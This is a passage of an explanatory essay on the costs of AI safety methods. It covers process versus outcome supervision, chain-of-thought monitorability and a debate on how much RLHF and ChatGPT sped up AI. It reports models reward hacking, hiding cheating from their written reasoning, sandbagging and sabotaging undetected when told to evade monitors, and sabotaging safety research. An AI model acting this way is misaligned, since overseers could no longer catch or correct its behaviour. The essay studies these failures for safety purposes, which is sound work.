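A single step with a 10% chance of being right therefore keeps the score below 0.1, however good the other steps are. A second reward model learned to judge only whether solutions reached the right answer. A computer can check the answer, so this model needed no human marking and learned from more than ten times as many solutions.

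To compare the two, the researchers had the GPT-4-based model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest.

| How the solution was picked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Taking the most common answer | 69.6% |

Process supervision had a performance tax of $72.4 - 78.2 = -5.8$ points compared with outcome supervision. It also did better when there were fewer solutions to choose from, and on recent exam questions in calculus, physics and chemistry.

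The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was imperfect. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on much smaller models, using the large step-trained reward model in place of the human markers. This time every reward model saw the same solutions, and process supervision still did better at every amount of data. Part of the gap came from solutions like attempt C. Outcome supervision did noticeably better when the large reward model judged whether a solution was sound than when a program only checked its answer.

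In an earlier DeepMind study, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that process and outcome supervision gave similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the smaller amount of step-by-step marking in that study. If they are right, the tax was about zero with a little marking and became negative only with a lot. The marking also adds a large development tax, since labels for outcome supervision can be generated automatically.

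The experiment had two other limits. It measured accuracy but not the safety benefit, which was argued for but never tested. It also used the reward models only to pick solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions, a natural next step that the researchers deliberately left for later.

### What developers did instead

OpenAI was already getting good results from another approach, training models that form their own chains of thought, or written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that an internal project in mid-2023 first convinced him that the company could scale up this training. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

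OpenAI has not published in detail how it rewards these models. The clearest description is in its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which describes training as a search for whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a highly rewarded final answer. It describes the reasoning as a private space where the model can think freely without being punished. This amounts to outcome supervision, though the paper doesn't call it that and its description leaves room for exceptions.

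DeepSeek published far more. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a model called R1-Zero with no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and simple rules rewarded it for a correct final answer in the right format. The training then compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

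If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right solution gets about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training makes everything in the right solutions more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. This would reinforce attempt C along with attempt A. But over many thousands of solutions, sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so training tends to favor them.

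R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also started checking its own work and trying other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek had suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning a model tried.

DeepSeek lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, because automatic marking may be poor and human marking doesn't scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the rest of the training process.

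Exploitation explains how OpenAI and DeepSeek could both be right. DeepSeek agreed that step-level reward models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. The GPT-4-based model that wrote those solutions wasn't trained on the reward model's scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit them. A model trained on those scores gets better at producing whatever the reward model overrates. Process supervision therefore had a negative tax for picking solutions, but apparently a positive one for training the model that writes them. The size of that positive tax is unknown because DeepSeek gave no accuracy figures for its failed attempt. DeepSeek also cautioned that the failure doesn't show the method can't work.

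Other open developers made similar choices. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported the same month that it had trained Kimi k1.5 without step-level reward models, and Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic and Google say too little about their rewards for outsiders to tell how much they use either method.

The result fits the argument that companies adopt what benefits them. OpenAI expected developers to follow performance, and they did, but the less safe method performed better. OpenAI had said only that a negative tax could increase adoption, and that nobody knew how far its finding would extend beyond mathematics.

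Process supervision may still return for problems where there is no answer to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice largely to a program's ability to check answers in mathematics and code, and suggests that final-answer rewards may not be enough for tasks like creative writing. Proofs are a good example, because the conclusion is known in advance and the task is to find the reasoning that leads to it. DeepSeek had given up on judging reasoning in January 2025, but for DeepSeekMath-V2, released that November, it trained one model to find flaws in proofs and rewarded another for proofs that held up. This method judges a proof as a whole rather than step by step, but it does reward the reasoning.

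### Was process supervision safer?

A reward for good reasoning can only depend on what the model writes down, so the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while something else determines its answer. OpenAI researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. They penalised it for thinking about cheating, and a little of this training made it more capable and better behaved. With more training, it kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

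That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this monitoring a new opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Outcome supervision now had its own safety argument, because it doesn't grade the reasoning and so gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there.

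Some evidence supports this argument. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating, from what the monitor can observe. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its largest training runs and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise treats easily monitored reasoning as a possible by-product of training on checkable answers. But the link between a model's scores and its monitorability was weak and changed direction between models and subjects, so monitorability doesn't simply come from greater capability.

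The warning applies to some kinds of process supervision more than others. If training penalises a mistake in a written algebra step, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is usually to do the algebra correctly. Penalising a suspicious thought is riskier, because it is easier for the model to leave the thought out of its written reasoning than to not have it. When DeepSeek trained R1, it judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning.

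Outcome supervision still rewards cheating whenever cheating works, a problem OpenAI pointed out in 2023. It may produce a model that cheats more and leaves better evidence of it. Whether that is safer depends on whether the developer reads the evidence and acts on it.

### What developers will pay for readable reasoning

DeepSeek accepted a small tax, which it described as a slight loss of performance, to make its model's reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward also puts pressure on how the reasoning looks, but it targets the language used rather than what the reasoning reveals.

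OpenAI trained models of several sizes and let each reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But the small model was slightly less capable and needed more compute to answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI said that developers may need to accept this tax as the stakes rise, but did not say that it was doing so itself. It trained only one model of each size, and one was well off the trend.

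The company's firmer commitments have required smaller sacrifices. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on the reasoning, and promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. DeepSeek also left the reasoning alone, to get better performance, so until recently companies could keep reasoning readable without giving up much. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models and found that a person could generally follow the reasoning and find in it what was needed to reach the answer.

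Even a commitment that takes little work to keep can fail in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models. Redwood thinks a couple of weeks of one person's work would have produced a process that caught such errors fairly reliably, and that checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood credits the company for disclosing the error and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning.

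Reasoning seems to have become harder to monitor with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In March, OpenAI had found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that it was being monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better at this than its predecessor and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught.

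The cause is uncertain. *The Information* had reported that Astra used a new architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why this would matter. A model can only do so much thinking in one step of computation, so for hard problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a new design lets it do more in each step, it needs to write less. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the change, if real, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Gizmodo, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this sort.

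OpenAI reported the decline, says it takes the trend seriously, and calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research. It also uses a significant amount of computing to monitor Astra whenever the model uses tools. But it still released the model, arguing that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but a model that is better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning might also get fewer flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that the results should be read alongside the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

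OpenAI expects the problem to get worse. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain architectural changes. The measures are imperfect, but they suggest that monitoring will become harder as models grow more intelligent. Keeping reasoning readable might then mean giving up some of the most valuable improvements. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. In its statements, OpenAI doesn't specify how much capability it would give up to keep reasoning readable.

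### Why the sign can change

The tax on process supervision in mathematics was about zero in 2022, negative in 2023 and apparently positive in 2025. Models became much more capable over those years, and there is a simple reason why that would favour outcome supervision. In DeepSeek's method, a group of 16 wrong solutions teaches the model nothing, because all the rewards are equal. If the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one right solution is

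$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 15% when $p$ is 1%, and about 97% when $p$ is 20%. A weak model therefore learns almost nothing from final answers on hard problems, so marks for each step help it a lot. A stronger model gets plenty of right answers to learn from, while mistakes in the marking of its steps start to hold it back. This fits DeepSeek's experience, where training on final answers failed to improve smaller models but worked on larger ones.

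Capability can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI and DeepSeek also used their reward models for different purposes. But the mechanism suggests that a negative tax can disappear just because models improve, even if the safety method works as well as before.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a related way in which costs depend on capability. In this paper, the safety tax is the amount people *need* to spend on safety to avert the danger, as a percentage of what they spend on capability. It can't be negative, but it can rise and fall. Some problems are once-and-done, meaning that after someone finds a solution, applying it costs very little, as with fire-resistant building materials. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where every advance opens new ways to attack.

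Suppose safety needs $1 million of work when capability spending is $10 million, and $20 million when it is $100 million. If that second sum solves the problem for good, the tax soon becomes trivial. If the problem keeps growing with the technology, it never does:

| Spending on capability | Required tax if the problem is once-and-done | Required tax if it is ongoing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 10% |
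| $100 million | 20% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 20% |

In most real problems, the safety tax peaks and then falls to a lower permanent level. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether people manage to bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent level is. A method with a negative performance tax meets part of the safety requirement without anyone having to be persuaded to use it. But if it does so only while the requirement is low, that is little evidence about whether companies will bear the tax at the peak.

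Cotton-Barratt expects that peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would struggle to gain enough power on their own to cause a catastrophe, and by the time AI is vastly smarter, researchers will probably have worked out how to build it safely. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, partly because progress in capability is easier to measure. It could also automate safety research faster, which would lower the tax. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, and warns that a change in how people build AI could make earlier safety investments less relevant. OpenAI's 800,000 marks became less relevant in roughly this way when developers switched to training on final answers.

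Some alignment researchers argue that no method will ever eliminate the trade-off between safety and capability. An AI that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't, and an AI with unrestricted access to money and the internet can do more good work and more damage. So these researchers would not reject a safety proposal merely for having an alignment tax. They would reject it if the tax were infinite, meaning the safe system could never do what the unsafe one can, and the safe system were also too weak to help with safety research.

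Testing before release, one of their examples, shows how a negative tax and a trade-off can exist together. Suppose testing finds faults worth $10 million to the company in the first week, $4 million in the second and $1 million in the third, while each week of delay costs $3 million. Two weeks of testing earn the company $8 million, and a third week loses $2 million. Three weeks still leave the company $6 million better off than no testing, so the tax is negative, but a company that cares only about profit will stop after two.

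## How much did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best case for measuring how much a profitable safety method speeds up AI. Paul Christiano helped develop it for safety reasons, and it was later used in ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom. Guesses about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF range from a few days to about four months. The lowest and highest guesses differ partly because they are estimates of different things, and partly because people disagree about what would have happened without RLHF.

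### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine learning researchers at the time thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, according to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He considered simulating the feedback with a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In the resulting experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

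An early attempt with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first language model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work that became InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

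A different team, led by John Schulman, made ChatGPT. In an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI* (2024), Schulman said his team built it on GPT-3.5, a stronger base model that OpenAI finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, and for a while people at OpenAI were so excited about it that they forgot about chat. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

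### Ten billion dollars

In his post that same January, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits. He said that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could remove many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on the post, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect. He doubted that anyone else would have done the work instead. He said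 that long after GPT-3 came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

Christiano thought three things mattered more than training on human feedback. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to the public instead of serving developers, it had made the model very easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would soon have discovered what the models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

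He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. If ChatGPT accounts for $10 billion, the same reasoning would assign huge sums to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of the transformer and much else, and these would add up to far more than all the money there was. Another commenter replied that such effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each one's effect is the whole company. That seems right, but it also means the $10 billion isn't RLHF's share of a fixed sum.

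Habryka then tried to show that the $10 billion figure was plausible. He put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside large companies. He guessed that this varies by about 50% depending on conditions, and that half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on how well products do. $10 billion is 8–20% of that, a believable share for the most successful AI product of its time. After seeing the UBS estimate, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's effect by 50%.

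A third commenter thought the total was inflated. It included $50 billion from each of four big technology companies, enough for each to pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment. The commenter guessed that the four together would invest only about $50 billion. But a smaller total makes ChatGPT relatively more important. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is about 7% of that.

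Later figures suggest that ChatGPT may have redirected AI investment more than it increased the total. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2024), private investment in generative AI rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to about $25 billion in 2023, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. So $10 billion is a reasonable guess for the extra money going into systems like ChatGPT, but some of it would otherwise have gone to other kinds of AI.

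### From dollars to weeks

Christiano was mostly willing to accept the $10 billion, which is 2% of $500 billion or 5% of $200 billion, once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year.

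Christiano gave no formula, but listed things the answer depends on, such as how fast investment was already growing and how quickly its returns diminish. A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose investment rises by a share $s$ for one year, and progress grows with investment raised to the power $a$. The extra progress, in weeks at that year's pace, is

$$52 \times \left((1+s)^a - 1\right)$$

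If $a$ is 1, progress is proportional to money. If $a$ is ½, it takes four times as much money to double the pace.

Habryka accepted the method but thought money attracted by ChatGPT was worth more than the average AI dollar, because much of it would go directly towards AGI, so he multiplied its effect by 3 to 5. The last two rows of the table use a multiplier of 4.

| Extra investment for one year | Weeks gained if $a = 1$ | Weeks gained if $a = ½$ |
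|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2% × 4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 5% × 4 | 10.4 | 5.0 |

The multiplier comes from another of Habryka's guesses, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If 11% of AI money was already going to AGI research, an extra dollar of it speeds up AGI as much as five average dollars of AI spending. If the share was 26%, the extra dollar does as much as three. So a multiplier of 3 to 5 is consistent with the tenfold guess, provided nearly all the new money went to AGI research. If only half did, the multiplier would be about 1.7 to 2.8.

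Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's answer was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly affected the race between companies, and for the new money attracting more. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have made a difference of 1 to 4 weeks. As Habryka acknowledged, the disagreement is not large given how rough the inputs are.

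How long the extra investment lasts matters as much as the multiplier. If ChatGPT raised investment for three years instead of one, every figure in the table roughly triples, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks no longer looks unusually high. If most of the money would have arrived a few months later anyway, the increase lasts only those few months. The estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF. Attributing half of Habryka's figure to RLHF gives 4 to 8 weeks, while Christiano would attribute very little of his 1 to 4 weeks to RLHF.

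The "few days" in Christiano's post is his estimate of how much his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI. In a footnote he added much later, he made the "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is a little over four days. This doesn't conflict with an estimate of weeks for ChatGPT, which was the work of many people. Christiano also thinks the better argument against his record is about safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all, not RLHF in particular.

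### What would OpenAI have used instead?

Habryka's case depends on RLHF having no good substitute. In January 2023, the most readily available evidence on this came from two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and the answers that people had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF, including a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

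This comparison may not isolate the effect of the training method. OpenAI said that it trained its models on the best data available at the time, so the two models may also have had different data. Users also disagreed about how much better ChatGPT was. One commenter had run small Turing tests (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person) on text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive. Within hours of ChatGPT's release, the same commenter felt that it was much better at dialogue. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

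More importantly, text-davinci-002 also learned from human feedback, because people had rated the answers it imitated. Some researchers count this as a form of reinforcement learning. So comparing the two models shows at most that the reward model and its training algorithm added little. It doesn't show what a model would be like without human ratings of its answers.

The release dates are better evidence for Christiano's view. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers only two days before ChatGPT, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. It had full RLHF but lacked ChatGPT's free chat page, which suggests that RLHF alone was not enough to attract wide attention.

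Schulman's account, given more than a year later, supports part of each man's case. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by training OpenAI's models themselves. Schulman thought they could have come "pretty close" if they had access to GPT-3.5, but not with a single round of training on answers written by people. A model can't imitate such answers perfectly, because some are beyond its abilities. They would have needed several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them, and the model learned from the edited versions.

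Christiano was probably right that OpenAI didn't need reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but wrong if he meant that a good collection of dialogues would have been enough. The substitute Schulman described still has people repeatedly correcting a model's own answers, and he said it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. OpenAI might have built such a process without the earlier work on RLHF, since it is a fairly obvious thing to try when the first round disappoints.

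Schulman also thought the chat format helped a lot. The people who wrote and rated answers knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave, whereas the instruction to "complete this text in a helpful way" confused them and the model. This is close to Christiano's view that training the model for conversation mattered more than the algorithm.

### Sydney and the worst answers

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Habryka thought the episode settled much of the argument. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka said, using RLHF instead made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. He expected Microsoft to need RLHF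 to fix the chatbot.

Christiano's side reasonably replied that Microsoft might have done the training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while two models without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA, did not. Sydney also read web pages while it answered, which gave users an extra way to provoke it.

Later information weakens Habryka's inference further. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. According to Schulman, OpenAI trained the first assistant versions of GPT-4 using everything it had developed for its instruction-following models, its main reinforcement learning project, and they still sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers. So a developer could use RLHF on GPT-4 and get something like Sydney. Sydney was also not a commercial disaster. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept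 the product running.

But the episode did produce a better version of Habryka's argument. A commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how often it gives terrible answers. Suppose one model gives a terrible answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and another in one of every 10,000. A test of average quality would hardly distinguish them. But with ten million conversations a day, the first would give 10,000 terrible answers daily and the second 1,000.

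Meta's experience with Galactica fits this argument. Meta released the model two weeks before ChatGPT came out and took down the public demo within days, after people complained that it made things up. According to an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023), the two models used the same basic technology, but OpenAI had hired hundreds of people to correct and rate its model's answers. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had trained Galactica on scientific papers and offered it as a tool for scientists, who had good reason to be unforgiving about invented facts.

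### How long would the boom have waited?

Google provides the best evidence of what another company would have done, because it already had a chatbot, LaMDA. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, has said that Google kept it internal because of worries about public relations, including a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had quickly taught to write racist messages.

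In October 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that the chatbot still had a lot of issues, NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports. In April 2026, he said that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" than the one Google showed in public, and that the company may have had a higher bar for quality than others did, according to PPC Land.

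These accounts support Habryka on why there was no earlier ChatGPT. Google had a capable model and the idea of a chat product, but the model didn't behave well enough, which is the problem RLHF is meant to solve. But the accounts support Christiano on how long the wait would have been. Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was only months behind, so "a few months" may be too short. Still, Google announced a rival, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it can't have been very far behind.

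Others could also have developed RLHF. Researchers had been teaching simple agents through human feedback since the late 2000s. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, so Habryka's list of labs with such a system is incomplete. However, Habryka had asked for examples that didn't descend from Christiano's group, and Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had led that group before Christiano.

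Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what Schulman would have done. Christiano thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good whatever the safety researchers did, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from the project if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on alignment, so Habryka seems to have been right about his motives, but that doesn't show that Schulman would have given up the project or that nobody else at OpenAI would have taken it on.

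Christiano suggested that it makes more sense to ask how much sooner ChatGPT made investment happen than how much investment it added. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if it would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by about 15 weeks. Powerful AI would then arrive at most about 15 weeks sooner, and probably less, because some of what it needs, such as new chip factories, takes years to build and was already under way. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks is 7% to 27% of that maximum. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would mean that powerful AI arrives sooner by at least half of the 15 weeks, which seems too much unless GPT-4 would have caused less excitement without RLHF.

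That last possibility is serious because GPT-4 also used RLHF. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if GPT-4 had not gotten people's attention, a later model such as GPT-4.5 might have. Without any good way to make models behave, the wait could have been much longer than 15 weeks, though there would also have been a large reward for finding one.

Measuring the effect in time also avoids a problem with the $10 billion figure, which depends on when people calculate it. ChatGPT's launch reportedly caused a "code red" at Google (Fortune, 2023). Google then began work on its Gemini models and merged its two main AI labs. ITPro reports that Microsoft and other large companies also stepped up their AI development. Google's yearly capital spending, on items such as data centres and chips, has since grown from about $30 billion to about $180 billion.

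If the sixfold growth in spending took three years and ChatGPT moved all of it forward by three months, spending at any given time would be about 16% higher than without ChatGPT. In 2026 that would come to $25 billion at Google alone, far more than Habryka's figure for the whole industry, even though it reflects a speedup of only three months.

Pichai's latest account also partly supports Christiano's belief that the underlying models mattered most. He said ChatGPT's launch was "a little bit of a buried launch" and suggested that the more important warning for Google was how much OpenAI's models had improved at writing code. Schulman recalled that GPT-3.5 was already good at code before his team turned it into an assistant.

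### Does delay store up a faster jump?

Christiano had another defence of RLHF that holds even if it did bring the boom forward. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested even faster once they found out how capable it was. The most abrupt progress would then have come closer to the point of danger. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a company that has spent only $1 billion can easily spend ten times as much on its next model.

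In October 2023, he gave the Dwarkesh Podcast rough numbers. If AI were slowed by a year at that point, faster progress later would make up half to two thirds of the delay, leaving a net delay of only 4 to 6 months. Similarly, speeding AI up by 12 weeks would bring powerful AI forward by 4 to 6 weeks, which would still be harmful, though less so.

It can become a benefit if later weeks are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a week of delay now costs $c$ weeks later, and a later week is worth $v$ times as much for safety. The delay is worthwhile only if

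$$1 > cv, \quad \text{i.e. if} \quad v < \frac{1}{c}$$

With $c$ between ½ and ⅔, delay does harm once a later week is worth more than 1.5 to 2 times an earlier one. Christiano believes most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, because only those systems will show realistic versions of problems like deception. He also says very little work on AI risk happened in a typical week of 2018. On those assumptions, it was worth losing a week in 2018 to gain half a week near the end.

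By late 2023 he thought the trade had become worse, because governments had started to pay attention and there was more useful work to do in the present. He still thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, though he was unsure and thought it much less harmful than speeding up AI as a whole. His post had suggested a less cautious position, saying that the later catch-up would cancel *most* of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

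ChatGPT is decent evidence that this kind of backlog exists. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 for most of 2022, but few other people knew how good language models had become. When ChatGPT was released, 100 million people found out in two months. A later release would probably have produced a bigger shock.

The argument is weaker for computing power, because chip production can't grow as quickly as funding. Christiano made a similar point about a pause in AI development. He argued that a pause would be harmful if Nvidia kept making AI chips throughout, but that Nvidia probably couldn't, because its production depends on demand. The same should apply to a world without ChatGPT. Chip makers would have had fewer orders, and companies that started late would have faced shortages. PPC Land reports that Google was still short of computing power in April 2026, even with its $180 billion,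 and that Pichai didn't expect the leading memory makers to expand quickly. So a late boom would have been more abrupt in some ways, but the shortage of chips would have limited how fast companies could catch up.

The argument also assumes that people would rush ahead once they discovered what AI could do. One commenter asked whether it would be better if they agreed not to. Christiano would presumably answer that such an agreement is more likely if people find out early and have time to debate it. That is plausible, but the companies that found out in 2022 mostly responded by racing.

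Christiano also thinks it's unwise to slow AI down by making it worse at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. On the podcast, he accepted that alignment makes AI more usable for everyone, including authoritarian governments, which could use it to replace the people they now depend on. He thinks someone worried about this should first try to limit computing power or the most capable models, because giving up alignment sacrifices more than almost any other way of delaying AI.

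### Did harder alignment work need RLHF first?

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if RLHF had made later safety work possible. Christiano never considered it a full solution. It fails when people can't judge whether an answer is good, and a model might behave well only until it has a chance to do serious damage. But he argued that it would be hard to work on those problems before someone had built the basic version. If nobody had tried RLHF, few people would listen to warnings about how it might fail, particularly while models had plenty of cruder faults. More ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and their training depends on learning from expensive human judgements.

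One critic objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and is the main effect that anyone has in most of science. He also thinks the timing was favourable, because his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and companies would have developed it later, once it did. If so, safety researchers gained several years of practice while the boom started at about the same time as it would have otherwise. That conclusion holds only if the early research did not also make ChatGPT possible sooner. OpenAI's first RLHF systems for language models took years to build, so it is hard to believe that the early research made no difference to when ChatGPT became possible.

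Christiano himself gave a good argument against the value of starting early. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well on GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only on later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with small models.

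The results since then are mixed. Debate, one of the main methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to, has made slow progress. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at DeepMind found that debate helped the judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results on other tasks were unclear. Research on how training goes wrong has made much more progress. Anthropic's 2025 experiments, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to sabotage safety research, needed a capable model and a working reinforcement learning system. They are the kind of research Christiano meant when he wrote about studying realistic failures. But they came eight years after the first RLHF paper, which also fits his view that much of the work had to wait for better models.

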